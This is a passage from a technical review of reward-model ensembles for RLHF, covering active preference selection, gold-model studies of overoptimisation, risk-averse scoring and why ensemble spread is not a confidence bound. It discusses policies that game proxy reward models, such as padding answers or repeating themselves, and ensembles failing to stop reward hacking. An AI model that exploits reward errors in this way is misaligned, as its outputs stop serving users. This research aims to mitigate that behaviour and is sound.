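p_upper = σ(upper_j − lower_k), p_lower = σ(lower_j − upper_k).

This calculation pairs the top of one response's range with the bottom of the other's. Members that overrate one response may overrate the other too, so the resulting range for the score difference is at least as wide as the one computed from each member's score difference.

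With c = 1 and sample standard deviations, the scores in the example run from 1.85 to 2.35 for A, 1.57 to 4.43 for B, −4.90 to −2.70 for C and −5.30 to −3.10 for D. The five rules that use the ensemble then choose as follows:

| Rule | What it looks for | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | The widest range between p_lower and p_upper | C and D |
| Double Thompson sampling | The best response in each of two random draws | A and B |
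| MaxMinLCB | The response with the best worst case, and its most dangerous rival | B and A |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | The best response in one draw, the worst in another | A or B, with C or D |
| DeltaUCB | The largest p_upper | B and D |

Dwaracherla and colleagues draw one ensemble member and use its scores for every response. Melikidze and colleagues instead draw each response's score separately, uniformly between its lower and upper score, which discards any tendency of the members' errors to move together.

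DRTS and DeltaUCB are new methods based on the hypothesis that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is. Melikidze and colleagues compared them with four baselines that do not use the ensemble. One picks pairs at random. The original UltraFeedback rule has the judge score four random responses and pairs the best with one of the others. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen always pairs the answers of a 32-billion-parameter and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, and treats the larger model's answer as better without using a judge.

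The judge was a language model too, Qwen 3 235B. It scored each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the response with the higher average was labeled as preferred. Melikidze and colleagues computed these scores in advance, so a given pair would always get the same label, whereas human labels are much less consistent.

### Reward models and policies trained on the selected pairs

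For each rule, the team trained two new models on its pairs, both from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. One was a reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2. The other was a policy trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They scored the policy by its average on four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general response quality. The table shows the gains over the starting model and the average gap between the judge's scores for the preferred and rejected responses.

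| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Gap in judge's score | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 1.0 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 4 | 0.9 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 3.3 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 1.6 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.5 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.3 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
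| DRTS | 2 | 2.8 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.6 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Double Thompson sampling, the best rule in the earlier experiment, did worse than random choice on both measures. It found strong responses, averaging 4.9 and 4.6 out of 5, but Melikidze and colleagues argue that two such similar answers provide too little contrast to learn from. The results may differ because of how each team used its labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues' reward model had to pick the best of 100 responses from one language model, so it benefits from close comparisons among the leading candidates, while a policy trained by DPO also has to learn what to avoid.

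Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat policies trained on 60,000 pairs selected at random, by the UltraFeedback rule or by any of three older bandit rules (InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB). AlpacaEval 2, which measures response quality, accounts for about half of DRTS's average gain. Without that benchmark, the average gain is 0.083 for DRTS and 0.036 for random choice. Reward models benefited less from active selection, needing about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without it.

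Even that smaller benefit is uncertain. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection and training with five seeds and got average reward-model gains of 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as random choice in the table. The policy gains were 0.114 and 0.101, still more than twice those of random choice. DeltaUCB's reward-model gain in the table is about five standard deviations above its average over the seeds, so the two sets of runs probably differed in more than the seed. With a different set of 272,000 prompts, random choice gave a reward-model gain of 0.360, between DRTS at 0.348 and DeltaUCB at 0.383.

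It is also unclear how much the ensemble's disagreement contributed beyond its mean scores, though the results are good evidence for choosing pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. DeltaQwen produced the best policy with no ensemble and no labels, although its advantage disappeared under two alternatives to DPO and its reward model was poor. InfoMax, the rule that relies most directly on disagreement, produced a worse policy than random choice. It tended to select responses from small, older models, whose erratic answers made the ensemble's predictions uncertain. A direct test would set c to 0, so that DeltaUCB pairs the responses with the highest and lowest mean scores, but the team tried only c = 1 and c = 2.

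### Selection by policy uncertainty

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection without an ensemble. The policy generates its own candidate responses throughout training, and each round of labels is used to update it by DPO. The selection rule first keeps the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, as measured by the lowest average log probability of its own responses. From the responses to those prompts, it then selects the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

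The implicit reward comes from the formula for the optimal policy in the first section. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + a constant that depends only on the prompt,

so one can read a reward difference off the policy itself. Neither stage measures disagreement among reward models. A policy can also be uncertain simply because a prompt has many good answers. The experiment is therefore evidence about active selection in general and does not test ensemble spread.

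Oh and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B policies for harmlessness, helpfulness or instruction following. The evaluators included a small DeBERTa reward model, Skywork, the safety-focused Beaver-7B and three sizes of GPT-5. The researchers recorded how often the evaluator preferred the trained policy's responses to those of its starting point, and how much accuracy changed on seven general benchmarks.

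Active selection gave no consistent advantage over random choice on either measure, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. With DeBERTa as evaluator, some policies were clearly overoptimised, winning more than 90% of comparisons while losing over 10 points of benchmark accuracy. Selection prevented some collapses in Gemma-2B. Under DeBERTa, that model lost an average of 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 with selected ones. A few bad runs probably account for most of the loss with random pairs, since results varied widely between seeds (a standard deviation of 14.1 points).

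Oh and colleagues tested one selection rule on models of at most 7 billion parameters, so their result doesn't rule out gains elsewhere. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) report such gains in *COACT*, on mathematics problems with reliable labels. After four rounds on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, one of their base models reached 39.4% accuracy with pairs chosen by entropy and preference certainty, compared with 34.6% with random pairs. But random choice did slightly better in the first round on the harder MATH problems.

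### How many labels a guarantee requires

While these experiments show results for particular set-ups, Zhao and Jun (2026) prove in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* how many labels are enough under stated assumptions. They describe each pair by a vector z of d known features and assume that people prefer the first response with probability σ(z·θ), for one unknown vector θ. The goal is a probability of at least 1 − δ of identifying the preferred response correctly in every pair.

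For this goal the width of a confidence interval matters less than whether it includes zero. Suppose one pair has an estimated score difference of 2 ± 1.5 and another has 0.1 ± 0.4. The first interval is wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the preferred response is already settled. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule labels the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the interval − |estimated difference|,

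which is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. A rule that reduces the largest uncertainty would label the first pair.

The greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a standard design based on interval width. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, one a near-tie with a true difference of ε and the rest with a true difference of 1. Finding the sign of the near-tie takes on the order of 1/ε² labels. The standard design spreads its labels almost evenly, so it keeps labelling the easy pairs until the near-tie is settled and uses on the order of d/ε² labels in total. The greedy rule stops labelling each easy pair once its sign is clear, so it needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the standard design needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200.

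For the general case they analyse a second, more elaborate algorithm. Write w for the share of labels that each pair receives and H(w) for the average information per label, Σ w_z p_z(1 − p_z) z zᵀ, where p_z is the true preference probability. The main term in their bound is proportional to

ρ* = min over w of max over z of [zᵀ H(w)⁻¹ z] / (z·θ)².

The numerator measures how hard it is to estimate a pair's difference, and the denominator is small for near-ties. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound that applies to any method with the same guarantee. ρ* is at most 2.8 times the matching quantity in that bound if no true difference exceeds 3, and at most 19 times if differences can reach 5.

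The guarantee is less useful for deciding how many labels to collect. The algorithm's warm-up phase needs at least 12 · 64 · log 6 · d² labels, multiplied by another logarithmic factor. For 100 features (d = 100), that is over 13 million labels, while the language-model experiments above used tens of thousands. The proof also assumes that the features are fixed and that a linear function of them describes preferences correctly.

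Zhao and Jun find that near-ties are the most informative pairs, while DRTS and DeltaUCB benefit from pairs with large differences. These results concern different goals. Judging every pair in a fixed pool correctly requires many labels on the close pairs, because a single label on a near-tie is almost a coin flip. Melikidze and colleagues label each prompt's pair once and use it to train a policy, and this training benefits more from a clear contrast.

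### When selection paid, and what the upper score contributes

In both ensemble experiments that reported large savings, developers had many candidates per prompt, and the selection rule suited the later use of the labels. Variety among the candidates also helped. When Melikidze and colleagues kept only the 15 largest of their 30 models, the policy trained on DRTS's pairs performed much worse, but using the five largest and five smallest worked nearly as well as using all 30. Oh and colleagues drew all their candidates from the current policy, which may have limited variety, although Dwaracherla and colleagues also used a single model and found large savings with 100 candidates.

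For active selection to save money, labels must also cost more than the computing it requires. Melikidze and colleagues estimate 600 GPU hours for generating all the responses, another 600 for judging them all and 32 for the selection loop. By those figures, 10,000 actively selected pairs would take about 110 GPU hours because each prompt needs 30 responses, while 60,000 random pairs would take about 80 because each prompt needs only two. With a language model as judge, using fewer labels therefore saves no computing, and the benefit is a better policy. The saving could be large if people did the labelling, but neither experiment used human labels.

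DRTS and DeltaUCB both used upper and lower scores that nobody had shown to be valid confidence bounds. The tuned values of c suggest that they are not valid. DeltaUCB did best with c = 2 for training policies and c = 1 for training reward models, but if c set a confidence level, its correct value would not depend on how the labels were later used. Zhao and Jun's interval has a proof, but it holds only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on earlier labels. Their main algorithm therefore collects a new label for every comparison it selected and fits the final model only to these new labels. Their greedy rule skips this step and uses the interval only to rank pairs.

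Ranking can tolerate such errors because a response whose upper score is too high goes to the judge, and the label tends to bring the score down after one comparison. If every member underrates a response, however, its upper score is also low, and a rule that selects the best responses may never send it to be labelled. The developer then misses a good response, but the policy isn't pushed towards a bad one. Training a policy on lower scores can push it towards bad responses, because if a lower score is still too high, the policy learns to produce more such responses and no new label corrects the score.

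## Penalising disagreement when optimising against simulated human labels

To learn whether lowered scores protect a policy, researchers have to measure the quality of its responses. Testing best-of-n at n = 12,500 on 1,000 prompts requires judging 12.5 million responses. Coste and colleagues tested ensembles at that scale using the gold-model set-up that Gao and colleagues devised for single reward models.

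### A gold reward model in place of labellers

A large gold reward model supplies the labels for training smaller proxy models. A language model writes two responses to each prompt, and the one with the higher gold score is labelled as preferred. Researchers then optimise against a proxy and track the gold score of the resulting responses. Because the gold score defines true quality here, they can see where it stops rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons and trained on 90,000 of them. Proxies of every size needed about 2,000 comparisons to do noticeably better than chance. Beyond that, more data and larger proxies both led to higher gold scores.

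They think the eventual fall in the gold score comes mainly from responses unlike those in the training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training comparisons. A proxy may learn that length is good in itself, and a policy optimised against it will keep writing longer answers after length has stopped helping. An ensemble can catch this if its members extrapolate differently. Training makes the members roughly agree on familiar responses, but they can differ on unfamiliar ones. If they all reward length, though, they will agree on a very long answer and the ensemble won't catch the problem.

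Gao and colleagues warned that results from this set-up might not carry over to real labels, because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. A proxy and a gold model built from similar language models may share mistakes that a person would not make, and the gold score can't reveal these mistakes. The set-up also leaves out errors in the labels, such as people choosing a response that only appears to do what they wanted.

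Researchers still simulate human labels with gold models, which are now larger. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They report a scaling law that explains 97 to 99% of the variance.

### Five members and noisy labels

Coste and colleagues rebuilt the set-up from public models and data. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They trained each proxy for five passes over comparisons from 46,000 prompts and usually put five proxies in an ensemble.

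Gao and colleagues' labels contained no mistakes, whereas human labellers often disagree. Coste and colleagues therefore ran every main experiment twice, once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped at random. Random flips are a mild kind of error because they shrink the differences between scores but leave their order intact, so a reward model could still learn the right ranking from enough data. If a quarter of the labels for similar pairs are wrong, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry score difference is log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1 in favour of the better response. Human mistakes can be systematic, in which case more data only adds evidence for the wrong ranking.

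They compared single reward models with three of the rules from the first section: mean optimisation, worst-case optimisation (the lowest score) and uncertainty-weighted optimisation (the mean minus λ times the population variance). Only the last two lower a response's score because the members disagree, so comparing them with mean optimisation separates the benefit of penalising disagreement from that of averaging several models.

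### Best-of-n results

At 12,500 responses per prompt, the KL divergence is about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring the responses for 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor. For smaller n, Coste and colleagues reused the same responses. They ranked them by proxy score and computed how often each would have the highest score among n drawn at random. With four responses and n = 2, for example, the top response has the higher score in three of the six possible pairs, the second in two and the third in one. Averaging their gold scores with weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 gives the expected gold score for n = 2.

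With the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three ensemble methods improved the final gold score over the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones (the paper's abstract gives 70%). Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimisation showed no overoptimisation in either case, but mean optimisation did when the labels were noisy.

The percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a 75% gain, but the same rise from 10.4 to 10.7 is a gain of 3%. Win rates avoid this problem. Coste and colleagues also computed how often the gold model preferred the ensemble's response to a single reward model's, and with 25% label noise the results were:

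| Method and proxy size | Mean | Uncertainty-weighted (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The 75% gain corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons. Most of the gain comes from averaging, since the variance penalty raised the best-of-n win rate by only 0.4 to 3.6 points. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, worst-case optimisation also did about as well as the mean, winning 58.3% of comparisons. The penalty may matter more at higher n, because overoptimisation had begun with the mean but not with the variance penalty or worst-case optimisation.

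An ensemble also removes the need to guess which single reward model is safe to optimise against. When Coste and colleagues optimised against each of the five members separately, only some led to overoptimisation, and validation loss did not usefully predict which. The member with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while some with lower losses did.

### PPO and the small KL penalty

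The bottom two rows of the table concern proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this kind of training. PPO repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the policy slightly to favour those with higher scores. Penalising disagreement added 7 to 8 points here. This makes sense because best-of-n can only choose among the original model's responses, while PPO can keep changing the policy towards responses that the average score overrates. However, the win rates against individual reward models varied by more than 3 points, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

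Without a KL penalty, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimisation reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with coefficient β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in gold score. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that it missed much of the possible improvement. With noisy labels, optimising the ensemble mean worked best at β = 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the two conservative methods.

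Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value under mean optimisation, but by only about 20% under uncertainty-weighted optimisation with λ = 0.1. The smaller increase is expected, since uncertainty-weighted optimisation penalises variance. The growth under mean optimisation is more informative because it suggests that an unpenalised policy drifts towards responses that some members overrate, which is the assumption behind using disagreement as a penalty.

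The results did not depend much on the settings. Most reasonable values of λ worked, and the ensembles still helped with 35% label noise. Their gold scores stayed stable when PPO ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member usually added little.

When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model named the right one, then repeated that it was a major hub until the answer reached the length limit. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted policies avoided most of this repetition, but the ensemble did not prevent them from getting the distance wrong. They placed the airport 43 and 70 miles away, respectively, when it is about 14 miles from the city centre.

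These results are good evidence that penalising disagreement works when a gold model supplies the labels and the labelling errors are random. But Eisenstein and colleagues used human-labelled preferences and found that ensembles failed to prevent several kinds of reward hacking.

### A score set by an adversary

Coste and colleagues took their three rules from earlier work on optimisation and reinforcement learning, and chose λ by trying several values. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a June 2026 preprint by Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, derives all three rules from one formula. The preprint contains no experiments, so its advice on which rule to use is untested.

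The derivation treats the reward of a response as uncertain and imagines an adversary who wants to make it look low. Take the M members' scores as equally likely values. The adversary may replace the equal weights 1/M with other weights q_m, but pays β times the KL divergence between the new weights and the old. The response's score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

min over q of [Σ q_m r_m + β Σ q_m log(M q_m)].

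If changing the weights cost nothing, the adversary would put all the weight on the lowest score. With the cost, one sets the derivative with respect to each q_m to zero, subject to the weights summing to one. The solution is

q_m = exp(−r_m/β)/(M·Z), with Z = (1/M) Σ exp(−r_m/β).

Low scores therefore get more weight. Taking the logarithm gives β log(M q_m) = −r_m − β log Z. When one substitutes this into the total, the r_m terms cancel and only −β log Z remains. For a general distribution over rewards, the average over members becomes an expectation:

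score = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

In finance this is the entropic risk measure, a standard way to value an uncertain payoff for someone who dislikes risk.

In the first section, response A's scores were 2.1, 1.8, 2.4, 1.9 and 2.3, and response B's were 4.0, 3.5, 0.5, 3.8 and 3.2. Suppose that β = 1. A's scores are close together, so the adversary can't lower the result much by changing the weights. It keeps each one between 14% and 26%, which gives A a score of 2.07. For B, the adversary puts 84% of the weight on member 3, which gave the low score. This lowers the expected score from 3.00 to 0.97, but the penalty for changing the weights adds 0.97 back, so B's score is 1.94. A therefore scores slightly higher than B, although B has the higher mean.

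### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

The parameter β controls how far the adversary can go. When β is very large, any change to the weights costs too much and the score approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, the score approaches the minimum. One can see this by factoring out the lowest score, r_min:

score = r_min − β log[(1/M) Σ exp(−(r_m − r_min)/β)].

The sum inside the logarithm lies between 1 and M, so the score is at least the minimum and exceeds it by at most β log M.

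The variance penalty comes from assuming that the reward follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then E[exp(−r/β)] equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the score is

μ − σ²/(2β).

This is uncertainty-weighted optimisation with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions it is an approximation that leaves out skewness and higher-order terms, and it can go badly wrong when β is small. The table compares it with the exact formula for the five members, using the population variance:

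| β | A, exact | B, exact | A, normal | B, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.10 | 2.91 | 2.10 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 1.94 | 2.07 | 2.18 |
| 0.1 | 1.93 | 0.66 | 1.84 | −5.18 |

At β = 1 the two versions already choose different responses. B's scores are lopsided, with one very low value, and the variance alone doesn't reflect that. At β = 0.1, the normal version puts B far below 0.5, the lowest score any member gave it, so no reweighting of the five members could produce a score that low.

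Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal version as the default for small ensembles. Skewness and higher-order terms are very hard to estimate from a few members, and with five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. They divide by M − 1 to estimate the variance, which at β = 1 makes A the winner again, as in the first section. The exact formula has the opposite weakness when the members are a sample from a wider distribution. A small ensemble can easily miss the low scores in that distribution, so the formula's result is too high on average.

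### What the formula assumes

The symbol β already stands for the KL coefficient that keeps the policy near its starting point. Hahami and colleagues use the same value for the adversary "for simplicity" and say that the two need not be equal. Nothing in the derivation connects how far a policy should move with how much one distrusts a reward model.

Whether the adversary's coefficient is tied to the KL coefficient β makes a large difference in practice. Coste and colleagues used β = 0.01 with λ between 0.1 and 0.5, but tying the coefficients would require λ = 50, which would give B a score of about −79. The exact formula at β = 0.01 gives B a score of 0.52, almost the ensemble minimum, so with a weak KL penalty the tied version amounts to worst-case optimisation. Best-of-n has no KL coefficient, so tying cannot set λ there. If the adversary has a separate coefficient τ, then λ = 1/(2τ),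 and λ = 0.5 corresponds to τ = 1, a hundred times the KL coefficient. Developers would still have to tune τ.

The formula removes one difficulty with choosing λ, its dependence on the scale of the scores. Doubling both the scores and β doubles the adversary's score and leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

The pessimism comes from the adversary, not from uncertainty alone. If a developer only wants to maximise expected reward minus the KL penalty, disagreement makes no difference, because expected reward depends only on the mean score. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version, β log E[exp(r/β)], in which uncertainty raises the score. At β = 1, it gives A 2.13 and B 3.46. Using the pessimistic version is a choice to avoid risk, which is reasonable when optimisation will push the policy towards overrated responses.

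The result is therefore a risk-averse score, not a confidence bound. The derivation does not use true quality, and β does not set a probability that the score lies below true quality. If all five members overrate a response by 2, the score is also 2 too high, whatever the value of β.

### Penalising each response separately

All of these rules take the worst case separately for each response, which can be too pessimistic about the policy as a whole. Suppose two ensemble members score a policy's responses to two prompts. One gives 1 and 3, and the other gives 3 and 1. The average of the per-response minimums is 1, which is lower than either member's average of 2.

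In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) instead looked for one pessimistic reward function and applied it to all the responses. They proved that this is less conservative than penalising each response separately. Their method estimates uncertainty from a single reward model by comparing a response's internal representation with those of the training responses, so it doesn't need an ensemble.

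They also checked whether disagreement rises with the proxy's error, using a 13-billion-parameter gold model. On Reddit summaries, disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter members did not rise steadily as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened, and adding two more members did not help. The measure from a single 7-billion-parameter model did rise with the gap. They suspect that the smaller models had learned the preferences less well.

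For a fixed amount of memory, then, several small members may be worse than one larger reward model. Coste and colleagues argue that developers can build ensembles from larger models, because ensembles still helped with the largest proxies they tested. Finetuning five copies of an existing model also takes far less compute than pretraining a larger one. But PPO needs every member's score for every response, so all the members usually have to be in memory while the policy trains.

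### Sharing most of the network

Most designs that reduce an ensemble's computing requirements let the members share parameters. In Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, the members share one finetuned network and differ only in the final layer that turns its output into a score. Three members built on a 7-billion-parameter network therefore need about 7 billion parameters in total instead of 21 billion.

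Ahmed and colleagues tested three such heads with a 1.3-billion-parameter network and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, and trained the policy on the lowest of the three scores. Over three seeds, this policy reached about the same gold score as one trained with three separate reward models, and both avoided the decline that occurred with a single model. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that three heads may be enough and that more could add noise, though Coste and colleagues had found a clear gain from adding a fourth full reward model.

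Sharing the network limits what the members can disagree about, so the similar results suggest that three full members finetuned from one language model were not much more varied than members that share a network.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets each ensemble member make limited changes to the network. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns an update B·A, where A has only a few rows and B only a few columns. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 update has 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% as many as the full matrix. Each member then needs only its own updates and final layer.

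Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared three kinds of three-member ensemble: separate full models, heads on a shared network, and LoRA members. They used a 7-billion-parameter model with both simulated and human preferences. LoRA alone did poorly, so they first finetuned the whole network on part of the data. In best-of-n, the LoRA and full ensembles did best. The team couldn't fit the full ensemble in memory for PPO, where the LoRA ensemble did better than the shared-network one. On MT-Bench, a test with multi-turn questions, they scored 4.35 ± 0.12 and 4.20 ± 0.10 respectively, a small difference relative to the uncertainty.

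They also compared the mean with the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the two performed similarly. This agrees with the best-of-n win rates above, where averaging provided most of the benefit. But it is weak evidence against penalising disagreement, because they drew at most 200 responses per prompt in best-of-n. That gives a KL divergence of about 4.3 nats, roughly half of what Coste and colleagues reached, so there may have been little overoptimisation to prevent.

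LoRA members can also be too similar. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that different random starting points did not produce a satisfactory measure of uncertainty. They added a term to the training objective that rewards differences between the members' A matrices. To compute it, they stack the matrices and divide the sum of the stack's singular values by the square root of the sum of those values' squares. For two members with one row each, both of length 1, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are at right angles.

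Zhai and colleagues trained a policy on the ensemble's mean score minus a multiple of the standard deviation, alongside a KL penalty, and report that the uncertainty penalty was pivotal in reducing overoptimisation. But members with different parameters need not disagree informatively. The training objective fits the preferences with the members' average score, so two members with reward differences of 5 and −1 fit a comparison as well as two that both give 2. The member giving −1 ranks the responses the wrong way round, and that part of the objective does not correct it. The spread may therefore partly reflect how training divided the average among the members rather than what the data left uncertain.

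### Averaging the weights

Developers can merge the members of an ensemble into one reward model, so that they don't have to run all of them during policy training. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) did this by finetuning several reward models and averaging their weights. The method relies on the observation that models finetuned from the same pretrained network remain linearly mode connected, which means that performance stays good along the straight line between their weights. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce a model that doesn't work.

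If finetuning changes the weights only a little, the score is roughly a linear function of those changes, so the averaged model's score is close to the average of the members' scores. Developers get much of the benefit of mean optimisation while running only one model. But they lose the spread of scores, as Hahami and colleagues point out, so they can't use the minimum or a variance penalty. For response B, a weight-averaged model would return about 3.0, without showing that one of the five members had scored it 0.5.

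## Why the mean minus a standard deviation is not a lower confidence bound

A developer who keeps the members' scores separate can still compute the mean minus c standard deviations, which was 1.57 at c = 1 for response B in the five-member example (mean 3.00, sample standard deviation 1.43). The five scores alone don't justify concluding that B's true quality is very probably above 1.57, and the assumptions that would justify it often fail for reward models. Papers still often describe such numbers in statistical terms. *RewardUQ*, for example, uses the mean plus or minus c standard deviations as a confidence interval for the true reward, which would imply that conclusion about B.

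### What a lower confidence bound promises

Write r_true for the true quality of a response. A number L computed from data is a lower confidence bound at level 1 − α if

P(L ≤ r_true) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability on the left is the coverage, which is a property of the procedure rather than of any one result. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, define it over many hypothetical repetitions of the whole experiment, each with newly sampled data, new training and a new interval. For a reward model, each repetition means collecting new labels, training five new members and scoring response B again. A 95% lower bound has to lie below B's true quality in at least 95% of the repetitions.

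True quality also needs a zero point, which comparisons don't supply. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) sets the true reward for each prompt to average zero over the policy that produced the data. The calculations below assume that the members' scores and the true quality share such a zero point, because the coverage of a raw score is meaningless otherwise.

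To see what the mean-minus-deviation score covers, split each member's score into three parts:

r_m = r_true + b + e_m.

Here b is the error that all members share, and e_m is member m's own error, which depends on its seed.

### Seed spread and sampling error

When the members differ only in their seeds, their standard deviation s estimates the typical size of e_m but contains no information about b. Part of b comes from the labels the developer happened to collect, and a different sample would have moved all five members together.

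Sluijterman and colleagues call this part the classical error, because it is the only source of variance in models whose training involves no randomness. They assume that it averages to zero over repeated datasets. The variance of the ensemble mean around the true value is then

σ²_data + σ²_seed/M,

whereas s² estimates σ²_seed. The squared deviation therefore omits the first term and is M times too large for the second.

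The factor of M comes from the difference between a standard deviation and a standard error. B's standard deviation of 1.43 measures how far one training run typically lands from the average run. Its standard error, 1.43/√5 = 0.64, measures how uncertain that average is after five runs. One standard deviation is 2.24 standard errors, so if the members' own errors are normal, the mean of five runs minus one standard deviation falls below the long-run average of retraining about 96% of the time. This makes 1.57 a reasonable 95% lower bound on the average score from endless retraining on the same labels, but that average can be far from B's true quality.

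With c = 1, the probability that the score lies below the true quality depends on the size of the missing data-variance term. Suppose that all errors are normal with mean zero and that the variances are known. If the data variance is half the seed variance, the mean of five ensemble members minus one seed standard deviation lies below the true value 88% of the time. If the data variance is four times the seed variance, this falls to 69%.

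Some evidence suggests that the missing part is modest. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained ensembles on many reweighted copies of a dataset, which let them separate the uncertainty due to the seed from the uncertainty due to the data. Measured as mutual information, the data part was 0.21 to 0.55 times the seed part in four classification tasks. The ratio was highest in the task that most resembles training a small reward head, where a two-layer network on frozen features was trained on 900 images of skin lesions. Finetuning a small language model to sort news articles gave a ratio of 0.42. An ordinary ensemble captured most of the seed part and ranked the test examples in nearly the same order.

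Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture the larger component. Their theory assumes that the model can represent the true function, which they admit is doubtful for deep networks. The ratio also varies by problem. In Sluijterman and colleagues' regression experiment on protein data, the data part was larger with fewer than 5,000 training examples and remained significant with many more.

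### A linear head with no spread at all

Seed spread can also be exactly zero while the members are badly wrong. Take a reward model that consists of a frozen language model and a linear head, r = w·z, where z is the vector of features from the frozen model. Suppose that there is a single feature, the length of the response in hundreds of words, and that people choose the longer response in 75% of pairs that differ by one unit. The average Bradley-Terry loss is

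−0.75 log σ(w) − 0.25 log σ(−w).

The second derivative of the loss is σ(w)(1 − σ(w)), which is always positive, so the loss is strictly convex and its only minimum is at w = log 3 ≈ 1.10. Every member trained to convergence reaches this weight, regardless of its starting weight or the order of the data. If one response is five units longer than another, every member therefore scores it 5.5 higher. If the extra length is padding and the true difference is zero, every member overestimates the difference by 5.5, but the standard deviation is 0, so no value of c changes the score.

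The same holds with thousands of features if the labelled pairs determine the weights in every direction or the loss penalises their squared size. If neither is true, gradient descent keeps each member's random starting value in the undetermined directions. The members then disagree by an amount that depends on how widely the developer spread the starting weights.

*RewardUQ* keeps its members apart by pulling each head towards its own starting point. Its heads are nonlinear, but a linear head shows what such a pull does to the spread. Approximate the average loss near its minimum by h(w − ŵ)²/2, where ŵ is the common solution and h = 0.75 × 0.25 is the curvature in the example. Adding κ(w − w⁰_m)²/2, with w⁰_m for the member's starting weight, moves the minimum to

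w_m = (h·ŵ + κ·w⁰_m)/(h + κ).

If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1 and κ = 0.01, the members' weights have a standard deviation of 0.05, regardless of the number of labels. The sampling error of the weight, however, falls from about 0.11 with 400 labels to 0.011 with 40,000. The spread is therefore about half the sampling error in the small dataset and nearly five times it in the large one. A developer could choose κ to make the two match at one dataset size, but they would differ again as labels were added.

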